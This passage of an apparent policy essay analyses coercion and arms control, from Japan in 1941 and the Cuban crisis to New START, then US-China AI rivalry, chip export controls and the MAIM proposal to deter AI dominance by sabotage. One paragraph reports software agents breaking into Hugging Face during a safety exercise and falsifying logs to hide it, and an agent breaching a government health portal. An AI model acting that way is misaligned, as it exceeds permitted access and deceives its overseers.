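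Iran probably has less capacity to enrich uranium than it had before the strikes, unless it has built or repaired plants in secret. It may also have more reason to want a bomb, and other governments know less about what it is doing. The American and European assessments can therefore both be partly right. Whether waiting helps the United States depends on whether Iran runs short of money before it can turn the hidden uranium into a weapon, and outsiders cannot estimate with any confidence when it could build one.

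American statements may also be weakening the pressure. Early in December Trump said the United States no longer felt it needed an agreement, according to Anews' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026). He may have wanted to show patience, but if Iranian leaders conclude that no concession would end the blockade, p and q become equal and the leaders gain nothing by complying.

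The war already counts against the idea that severe punishment quickly brings compliance. More than nine months after the February attack, Iran had not admitted inspectors to any bombed nuclear site. But whether coercion seems to have worked depends on when one judges it. The pressure seemed to have produced a signed agreement on 17 June 2026, but that agreement had lapsed by 17 August. We also cannot know whether the Geneva talks would have succeeded without the attack, or whether Iran would have used them to gain time. If Iran accepts limits in 2027, the date alone will not show whether it did so because the blockade had become unbearable, the demands had shrunk or the promises had become easier to believe.

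## Threats and arms control between great powers

Iran restrained the United States by endangering oil shipments and the Gulf states. A rival great power can do far more harm than Iran, perhaps as much as the coercer can do to it. A government that wants such a rival to stop building a weapon will seldom threaten to bomb the factories, because the rival's retaliation could be ruinous. Instead, it usually threatens to build more weapons itself and offers a limit that would bind both sides.

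### How a threat to outbuild works

Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. If only one state builds it, that state gains an advantage worth 50 and the other loses 50. Building costs 30. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each has spent 30. The table shows the result for one of the two states.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0 | −50 |
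| State builds | 20 | −30 |

Each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and lose 30 each, although they would prefer a mutual limit. A state's threat to match its rival is easy to believe, because it would lose 50 instead of 30 if it let the rival build alone. But its promise to stop is harder to believe, because it would gain 20 by secretly breaking the limit. Inspectors can make that promise more believable if they would discover cheating early enough for the other side to catch up.

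Now suppose the target is poorer, and building would cost it 60. If the coercer builds, the target would rather fall behind and lose 50 than race and lose 60. It would therefore accept a treaty that left it at a disadvantage worth 25. The coercer would accept the treaty too, since building alone would bring it only 20. Because the threat works through the expense of responding to it, we often cannot tell whether the threat or the expense produced a treaty. We can still ask whether the target would have cut its spending without the threat.

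In the compliance condition, C becomes what the target would lose if the coercer outbuilt it, and B includes the value of the coercer's own restraint. The probability p depends on whether the coercer's legislature will keep paying for weapons that take years to build. During those years the target can wait, build more weapons of its own or attack.

### Japan's choice in 1941

Japan attacked partly because it expected to grow weaker. The United States supplied about 80 percent of its oil. After the embargo began in late July 1941, the chief of the naval staff told the emperor that stocks would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. Congress had also voted in July 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, about 70 percent as strong as the American one in late 1941, would fall to 50 percent by 1943 and 30 percent by 1944. Washington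 hoped the embargo and the new ships would restrain Japan, but together they gave Japan a reason to fight soon if it was going to fight at all.

President Roosevelt also kept the terms of the embargo vague. He wanted to slip a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then", as Pauly recounts in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. On 3 September, Roosevelt answered Japanese concessions with new conditions. Three days later, Prime Minister Konoe warned an imperial conference that a permanent embargo would gradually weaken Japan's defences. The government decided to keep negotiating while it prepared for war.

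Pauly believes that Roosevelt lost the chance of a deal on 26 November, when he added ten more demands, but events in Tokyo make this doubtful. In October the army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw from China, and the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, resigned. On 5 November Tojo's new government set a deadline for diplomacy of about the end of the month, and the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed before the American note containing the demands reached Tokyo. The fleet could still have turned back, but the Japanese ambassador's flexibility in Washington is weak evidence of what the army would have accepted.

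Japan could hurt the United States badly in 1941 but could not expect to win a long war against a much larger economy. Its leaders hoped early victories would bring a negotiated peace. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Pauly quotes, writes that they saw the attack as a desperate operation on a terminally ill man.

### Why the Soviet missiles left Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped 36 medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of Washington. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and to make up for having only a few dozen missiles on Soviet soil that could reach the United States. The Americans had thousands of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union and far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, but a nuclear war could still have killed millions of Americans.

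Historians disagree about how much Kennedy's threat to invade Cuba, his public pledge not to invade and his secret promise to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey each contributed to Khrushchev's retreat.

For decades Americans heard mainly about the threat. Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark that "the other fellow just blinked" became the standard summary. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy encouraged this version. He told former presidents that he had rejected the Turkish trade, and he edited a draft magazine article that accused his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had favoured such a trade. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a letter from Khrushchev confirming the deal, Robert Kennedy handed it back. The president's aides kept the secret for more than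 25 years, so early studies that credited firmness alone relied on a record in which officials had hidden a concession.

According to a review in The American Scholar, Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly* treats the missile trade as the settlement of the crisis. Khrushchev clearly valued the trade, since he demanded it publicly on 27 October and sought written confirmation a day later. The United States kept its word, and the Air Force began dismantling the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy in April 1963 (National Security Archive, 2023).

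The historian Lawrence Freedman instead describes the withdrawal as an exchange for the pledge not to invade. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that Khrushchev would have settled for the pledge alone, which Pauly calls a minority view. The order of events supports Jervis. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to settle for a pledge, before he asked for the Jupiter missiles to be removed. According to Fursenko and Naftali, word of Robert Kennedy's offer reached the meeting on 28 October after Khrushchev had already told his colleagues that they must retreat.

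The American pledge not to invade Cuba mattered to Khrushchev only because he thought an invasion was possible, and his demands changed as he reassessed that danger. On 27 October, after concluding that the Americans probably would not attack, he added the removal of the Jupiter missiles to his demands. That day Soviet forces shot down an American plane, and Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that the United States would remove the missile bases in Cuba even if, "in the extreme case", it had to bomb them (Dobrynin's cable, quoted by AwesomeStories). The next morning Khrushchev was ready to settle for less. Fear of war therefore explains his retreat best. The pledge gave him some reason to think that retreating would end the danger, and the Jupiter trade made the outcome easier to accept but probably came too late to decide it.

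Kennedy's threat was also more dangerous than he knew. About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, with nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. He succeeded with a narrow demand. The Soviet Union withdrew missiles that had been in Cuba for a few weeks and kept every weapon it had at home.

### The naval treaty of 1922

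Limiting forces at home is a larger concession. Great powers have agreed to such limits several times after one side threatened an arms buildup, and three of these bargains are well documented.

| Agreement | Threatened build-up | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 10 American battleships and 6 battlecruisers | 525,000 tons of such ships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
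| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | American missile defences at up to 12 sites | Two sites and 200 interceptors for each side, halved in 1974 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 572 American missiles in Western Europe | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846 |

Congress authorised the sixteen American ships in 1916. By 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and Britain, deep in debt after the First World War, had ordered four new battlecruisers. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap thirty large American warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts.

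Japan probably had the most at stake. Its admirals believed they needed 70 percent of American strength to defeat an attack across the Pacific, and Hughes offered 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's cables, so Hughes learned that Tokyo would accept 60 percent if it had to, and he held out for that figure. Japan agreed after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which made a smaller fleet less dangerous for Japan.

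The head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, gave his reasons in a message home. He argued that Japan lacked the money to fight the United States and therefore had to avoid a war. He reasoned much like the poorer state in the example, which accepts an inferior position because a race would leave it worse off. The message is good evidence that the prospect of American building influenced Japan.

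The threat was weaker than it looked, though. Many in Congress no longer wanted to pay for the ships, and Senator William Borah had been campaigning for naval cuts since December 1920. Kato could have held out, hoping Congress would cancel them, but some were well advanced and the United States could easily afford to finish them. All three governments also wanted to save money and might have agreed on some limit without a threat, so the threat does more to explain why Japan accepted 60 percent than why there was a limit at all.

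The American programme had also helped start the race that the treaty stopped. Japan did not fully fund its own plan for sixteen large ships until 1920, four years after Congress acted. After 1922 the navies competed in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and a conference on cruisers failed in 1927. Japanese officers who resented the 60 percent ratio gained influence. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

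### Missile defences and the ABM Treaty

After the Cuban crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Over the next decade, the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from a few dozen to about 1,500, overtaking the American total of 1,054. Moscow had planned part of this expansion before the crisis, so the crisis cannot explain all of it.

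The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles when President Johnson announced an American system in 1967. Such defences can alarm a rival, because a state that could block retaliation might be more willing to attack first. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Johnson's system with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile bases. Soviet leaders feared American technology and cared more about limiting defences, while Washington cared more about limiting the number of Soviet missiles. In 1972 the two sides agreed to limit defences and, for five years, to stop adding missile launchers.

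Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger credited Safeguard with bringing the Soviet Union to terms. The timing gives some support to their claim. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted to keep funding Johnson's system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister said his government was ready to discuss limits. In late 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on defences alone, which suggests that they most wanted to stop the American system.

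But the Soviet Union had already halted work on part of the Moscow system, which suggests it no longer had full confidence in such defences. American officials and scientists had spent several years telling their Soviet counterparts that an attacker could overwhelm any defence by adding missiles. Prime Minister Kosygin had dismissed this argument in 1967, but it evidently became more accepted in Moscow. The American threat was also weak. Safeguard, the American missile defence system, survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. The United States completed only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months of it becoming fully operational in 1975.

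Shared doubts about missile defence best explain why both sides gave up nearly all of it. Safeguard, the American system, probably mattered more in securing limits on offensive missiles. Moscow wanted to stop Safeguard, so Washington could insist that a treaty on defences come with those limits.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. NATO would start deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in 1983, and in the meantime the United States would offer to negotiate. Moscow therefore knew four years ahead what NATO would deploy if the talks failed. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that NATO cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range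 missiles.

The Soviet government had a strong interest in stopping the Pershings, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. It also had reason to doubt that they would arrive, because millions of West Europeans were protesting against them. During the talks it offered to reduce its SS-20s in Europe but never to eliminate them. In 1982 the two negotiators privately worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, without any Pershings, but both governments rejected it. When the first missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

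At that point the threat seemed to have failed. The number of deployed SS-20s rose from under 150 at the end of 1979 to more than 400 by the mid-1980s, and Moscow sent additional shorter-range missiles to East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, insisted that any deal also limit Reagan's space-based missile defence plan. He dropped that demand in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

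Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Washington would probably have had little to trade for them if NATO had never deployed its own. Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head. He had good reason to say so, since he was defending an unequal bargain, but Soviet commanders did take the danger from the Pershing missiles seriously.

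The timing, however, supports the view that the change of Soviet leader mattered more. The American missiles had been in place for more than a year when Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors had responded by deploying more of their own. He also made concessions that no new deployment had forced on him, including a halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and a cut of 500,000 troops announced in 1988. Cost explains little, because these missiles took a small share of Soviet military spending. NATO's deployment probably shaped the treaty Gorbachev signed, since it gave both sides something to give up, but without a change of leader it might have led only to more missiles.

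### Build-ups that prolonged races

Weapons that a state threatens to deploy to secure an agreement often remain in its arsenal after the agreement is reached. In the 1960s American engineers developed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, partly to overwhelm the defences around Moscow. The ABM Treaty removed most of that need, but the United States kept deploying them, and the agreement on launchers did not limit warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its own within a few years. The American total of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet total grew even faster. Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles in 1973 partly to have something to trade, but the armed services were then unwilling to give them up.

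Reagan's plan for missile defence in space, announced in 1983, is the most disputed example. Its supporters say that fear of American technology led Gorbachev to negotiate. But at Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish all ballistic missiles, and failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the defence programme to the laboratory. They might not have been able to carry out such an agreement. The two countries signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons in 1991, after Moscow had stopped making it conditional on limits to the American plan.

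The 1922, 1972 and 1987 treaties do not show how often threats to outbuild a rival succeed, because they leave out arms races that ended without an agreement. In one such race, before 1914, Britain answered Germany's battleship programme by building faster, and by 1912 Germany was shifting money to its army. Britain had won the race, but talks on a formal limit failed that year, and the two countries were at war two years later.

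### Nuclear limits since February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the treaty's limits. Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China.

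Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia replied that Britain and France should be covered too. Both governments said in February that they wanted talks soon, but in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow has also hinted at a build-up of its own. The day before the treaty expired, its foreign ministry said it was ready to take "decisive military-technical measures" against new threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

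American officials have tried to bring China into talks since Trump's first term. In 2020 his arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States knew how to win arms races and "spend the adversary into oblivion". China did not join the talks, and its arsenal has since grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600. The warning did not prevent this growth, though it may not have caused it.

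China says it will not negotiate limits while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, puts the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads and the Russian one at 4,400, so a freeze would preserve a large gap. The article adds that China relies on secrecy to protect its weapons. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of them must survive an attack for it to retaliate, and inspections could help an enemy find them.

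These reasons make V large, but the threat to outbuild China adds little to C. The United States already has about six times as many warheads as China, and another thousand would hardly change China's position as long as some Chinese weapons could survive an attack. Better American missile defences would worry China more, but it could respond by building more missiles, as the superpowers did in the 1960s.

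China has also used arms control talks to apply pressure. It met American officials in November 2023, then suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said in November 2026 that Beijing had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American warheads in return for Chinese restraint. On the Polish site's figures, that cut would still leave the United States with nearly three times as many warheads as China. Trump called it "a hard thing to do".

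He made the remark on 19 November, just before meeting Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no limits. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement left out the usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. Xi may have been signalling flexibility, but officials have done little to follow it up. A day later, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with Washington, with or without China, according to Kommersant. On 25 November, a Kremlin aide said that no three-way consultations had yet been scheduled, the Russian news site Life.ru reported.

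China may accept measures that require less of it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests an agreement to give warning of missile launches, like the one China already has with Russia. China also voluntarily told the United States in advance about tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be for China, Russia and the United States to observe New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so the promise would require little of it. Without inspections, however, the other two might soon doubt that everyone was keeping the promise.

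## What the United States and China have at stake in frontier AI, and how each has met pressure

China would give up much more under a training cap than under the launch warnings and voluntary missile ceiling it might accept in nuclear talks, and the United States would give up a great deal too. Neither government has published an estimate of what it would lose by stopping, so the best evidence is what officials say about AI, what their governments spend on it, and what those governments have been willing to give up for it.

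### Is survival at stake?

American officials mostly describe the stake as a lead over China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, justified a rule on chip sales in the Federal Register (2026) by the need to maintain the country's "technological superiority". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government can value a lead highly without believing that the country could not survive losing it.

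When Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This wording sounds graver than the American, but Chinese officials use it in many disputes. Two weeks later the ministry also cited national security when it restricted exports of walking robots, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). American regulators had decided in July that some foreign robots posed an "unacceptable risk". Both governments invoke national security so freely that we cannot infer from this language that either believes its survival is at stake.

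Public spending suggests that each country has less than its survival at stake. In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for American chipmaking and research, around 6 percent of one year's defence budget. The third phase of China's state chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about a fifth of a year's official defence budget. Both sums cover several years and many kinds of chip. In 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. However, private companies pay for most frontier AI, especially in the United States, so a government might believe that its survival depended on the technology and still see little need to spend public money on it.

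Each government has also passed up chances to put AI first. In January 2026 the United States began to consider selling China the H200, one of Nvidia's powerful chips. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned amid a personal scandal. Trump confirmed that he and his officials had worked privately to bring Huang back, and said he had seen what was happening to the company and its shares, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). A president who thought Chinese access to such chips endangered the country's survival would probably have worried less about Nvidia's share price.

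China has ordered few H200s. Bessent says it is trying to build its own chips instead, although he thinks it is "probably many years behind". If Beijing believed that losing the race in the next year or two would end the state, it would have good reason to buy every H200 it could. It may instead expect a longer race, in which depending on an American supplier is the greater danger. The price may also have put buyers off, because Washington raised tariffs on the same class of chips when it loosened the controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

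Both governments therefore seem to regard AI as very important, but neither has acted as if its survival depended on AI. That could change quickly if a new model gave one of them a clear military advantage.

### Falling behind and losing control

A cap on frontier AI can increase a government's risk of being dominated by a rival, because the rival may already be ahead or may cheat. If the rival complies, though, the cap reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

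The table shows how this changes V, the target's loss from complying. Suppose a government's loss from losing control of AI would be 1,000. A cap that lowered the chance of this by 2 percentage points would then be worth 20 to it. V is the loss from falling behind minus this benefit.

| What the government believes | Loss from falling behind | Reduction in the chance of losing control | V |
|---|---|---|---|
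| AI will stay under control | 80 | 0 points | 80 |
| There is a small danger of losing control | 80 | 2 points | 60 |
| There is a large danger of losing control | 80 | 10 points | −20 |
| There is a large danger, but the rival will cheat | 120 | 3 points | 90 |

In the third row, V is negative, so the government would be better off with a cap and would accept one without any threat. In the last row, the government is just as worried about losing control but expects the rival to keep training in secret. A cap would leave most of the danger in place and put the government further behind, so this government would be harder to coerce than one that saw no danger. Convincing Beijing or Washington that AI is dangerous would therefore help only if each could also check what the other was doing.

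Statements about dangerous AI need sorting for the same reason. Bessent's warning about Chinese models concerns what China might do with AI, and he uses it to argue that the United States should stay ahead. That fear raises V, although it sounds like a concern about safety.

Xi Jinping has spoken more directly about control. The Global AI Governance Initiative he launched in October 2023 calls for AI always to remain under human control, and opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. A cap that fixed China in second place might be consistent with human control, but it would certainly violate the principle against holding countries back. Beijing has responded to proposals for a slowdown by talking about risks while leaving its developers free to continue, and nothing it agreed with Washington in 2026 would slow them down.

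### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to keep talking about advanced AI, in what the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

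In one recent incident, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 software agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

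A warning channel does not limit what anyone trains. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Trump accepted one but said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration has also opposed global regulation. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

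Bessent set out the American position in a speech on 10 November. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and had to limit shared risks while they competed. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Bessent did not propose a cap on capability, but the exchange of testing methods could matter for one later, because a cap would need tests that both sides accepted.

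After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always take part in decisions to launch major military operations. This agreement restricts the two sides very little, because both can still build whatever models they like. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already said that the September results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

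As of early December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two leaders will probably have to spend much of their time on trade. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

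### Chip controls without a demand

The United States has restricted China's access to the hardware for frontier AI since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the original rule, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. The bureau expanded the controls in 2023 and again in December 2024. These controls are the closest thing to a test of how China responds to pressure over AI, but a poor test of coercion, because the United States has rarely given China a way to end them.

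Exporters and buyers can meet the conditions for H200 sales, for example, but none of them requires the Chinese government to change a policy. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now decides case by case, provided the exporter can show that American customers will not have to wait for their own chips and that China will receive no more than half as many as those customers do. The buyer must keep unauthorised users out, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS explained that it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States, an aim Beijing could satisfy only by staying behind.

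China would face the controls whether or not it limited AI training, so in the compliance condition p and q are equal and the controls give it no reason to accept a cap. They work by keeping chips out of China, so they are closer to brute force than to coercion. We can judge them by how much they slow Chinese developers, but their failure to change Chinese policy is not evidence that threats fail.

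One part of the October 2022 package did contain a demand. BIS warned that if governments kept blocking American checks on how companies used imported goods, it would put those companies under stricter controls. China let checks go ahead, and in December BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from its list of firms it could not verify. The demand was narrow, and companies that passed a check could see the benefit. China also gave up very little, so its cooperation is no evidence of how it would respond to a demand to stop training.

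Chinese companies found ways around the hardware controls, including renting computing power in other countries. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). On 16 November it released a much broader rule, primarily to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American-based computing power in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening the controls while he prepared for talks about shared risks.

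Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A frontier training run can use many thousands, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. It can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

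The rule does coerce countries and companies outside China. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A data centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil knows what Washington wants, by when, and how to avoid punishment. The Chinese government cannot avoid the restrictions by complying, and can only make up the loss with its own chips or put pressure on Washington in return.

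China's Foreign Ministry called the U.S. rule restricting chip exports "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). However, the rule contains no demand that Beijing could meet.

Washington could turn the controls into coercion by offering to relax them in exchange for a cap. It has loosened them before, for the H200. But China would have reason to doubt that the relief would last. Its Commerce Ministry complains that the November rule broke understandings between the two leaders. A deal with Trump also might not bind the Democrats, who won the midterm elections and will have more power in the new Congress in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says they have signalled that they will push for strict controls on advanced chips.

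### China's leverage over minerals

China has used its own export controls more as a tool of coercion. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to American estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many other products.

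| Date | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The United States widens its chip controls | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | The United States announces tariffs on most countries | China restricts exports of seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | China broadens its rare-earth controls | Trump and Xi agree a truce in Busan, South Korea |
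| November 2026 | The United States restricts rented computing power | China threatens countermeasures but keeps its minerals ban suspended |

After the Busan meeting, the United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended the controls it had announced in October, along with the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

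The Straits Times article credits China's controls with helping make Washington back down. The timing supports this, and so does the suspension of the ownership rule, which China had strongly opposed. But the tariffs were raising prices for American companies, which gave Trump another reason to settle. The ownership rule was only about a month old, so suspending it mostly restored the earlier position. The United States kept its main chip controls. It loosened the one on the H200 a few weeks later, but Nvidia had been lobbying for that, so we cannot tell whether China's leverage played a part.

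China's controls had two advantages as a threat. Washington could get relief by changing its own recent policies, and China could restore the pressure quickly if the United States broke the deal. China has kept the option of restoring it. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January, about two weeks after the tariff truce is due to end. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements and the prohibition on exports to American military users also remain.

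China's threat to cut off supplies will weaken if the United States finds other suppliers. American officials have been urging other large economies to do the same. China has a reason to use its leverage sparingly, because each new cutoff encourages more companies to look elsewhere.

### Which government cares more?

China responded to the November rule less harshly than it had warned. Eight days after BIS released the rule, China extended the suspension. On 30 November it announced export controls on some advanced robots, to start on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes these controls as retaliation, but for the robot restrictions that the United States had imposed in July. The controls will also hurt Chinese companies. Unitree, a large robot maker, earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad, according to The Business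 Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), and its shares fell sharply.

China may have held back because it cares more about the truce than about rented computing power. It may also hope to get the rule softened. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Trump is Xi's best option, since divisions within the American administration are driving the new curbs. Or China may be saving its strongest threat for January. Letting the minerals ban return while the chip rule is in force would be better evidence of how much China values access to American computing power than any of its announcements so far.

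The American record is also mixed. Washington released the rule three days before a summit, at some risk to the truce. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy. The United States kept its controls on the best chips while China threatened American supplies of rare earths, which suggests that it values those controls more than whatever relief China was offering. Its concessions in Busan mainly concerned tariffs and a new rule about company ownership, so they are a poor measure of how much it cares about AI.

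Neither government has asked the other to stop training new models, so neither has had to show what it would endure to continue. China has kept developing AI without the best American chips, but it would have lacked those chips whatever it did. The United States has accepted lost sales to protect its lead, but it has never had to choose between giving up that lead and suffering a severe punishment. The evidence suggests that both would demand major concessions in return for a cap, and that at the end of 2026 officials in both countries were still more worried about falling behind than about losing control, but it does not show which country cares more.

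## Proposals to limit AI training by threat

Researchers have proposed several ways to back a demand for limits on AI training with a threat. The best known is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the idea and argued that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

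### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival lost control, the system could threaten everyone, and if it kept control, it might gain weapons that would let it dominate everyone else. Some of these weapons would give the rival a great advantage in conventional war but leave nuclear deterrence intact, while others would end nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing where an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles are.

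They also expect the lead to grow quickly, because developers may attempt an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A head start of a few months could then become a very large gap in capability. Fear of such a gap might lead a rival to strike first. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, so the episode is better evidence that governments consider such strikes than that they carry them out.

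The threatened response would begin with spying and covert sabotage. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

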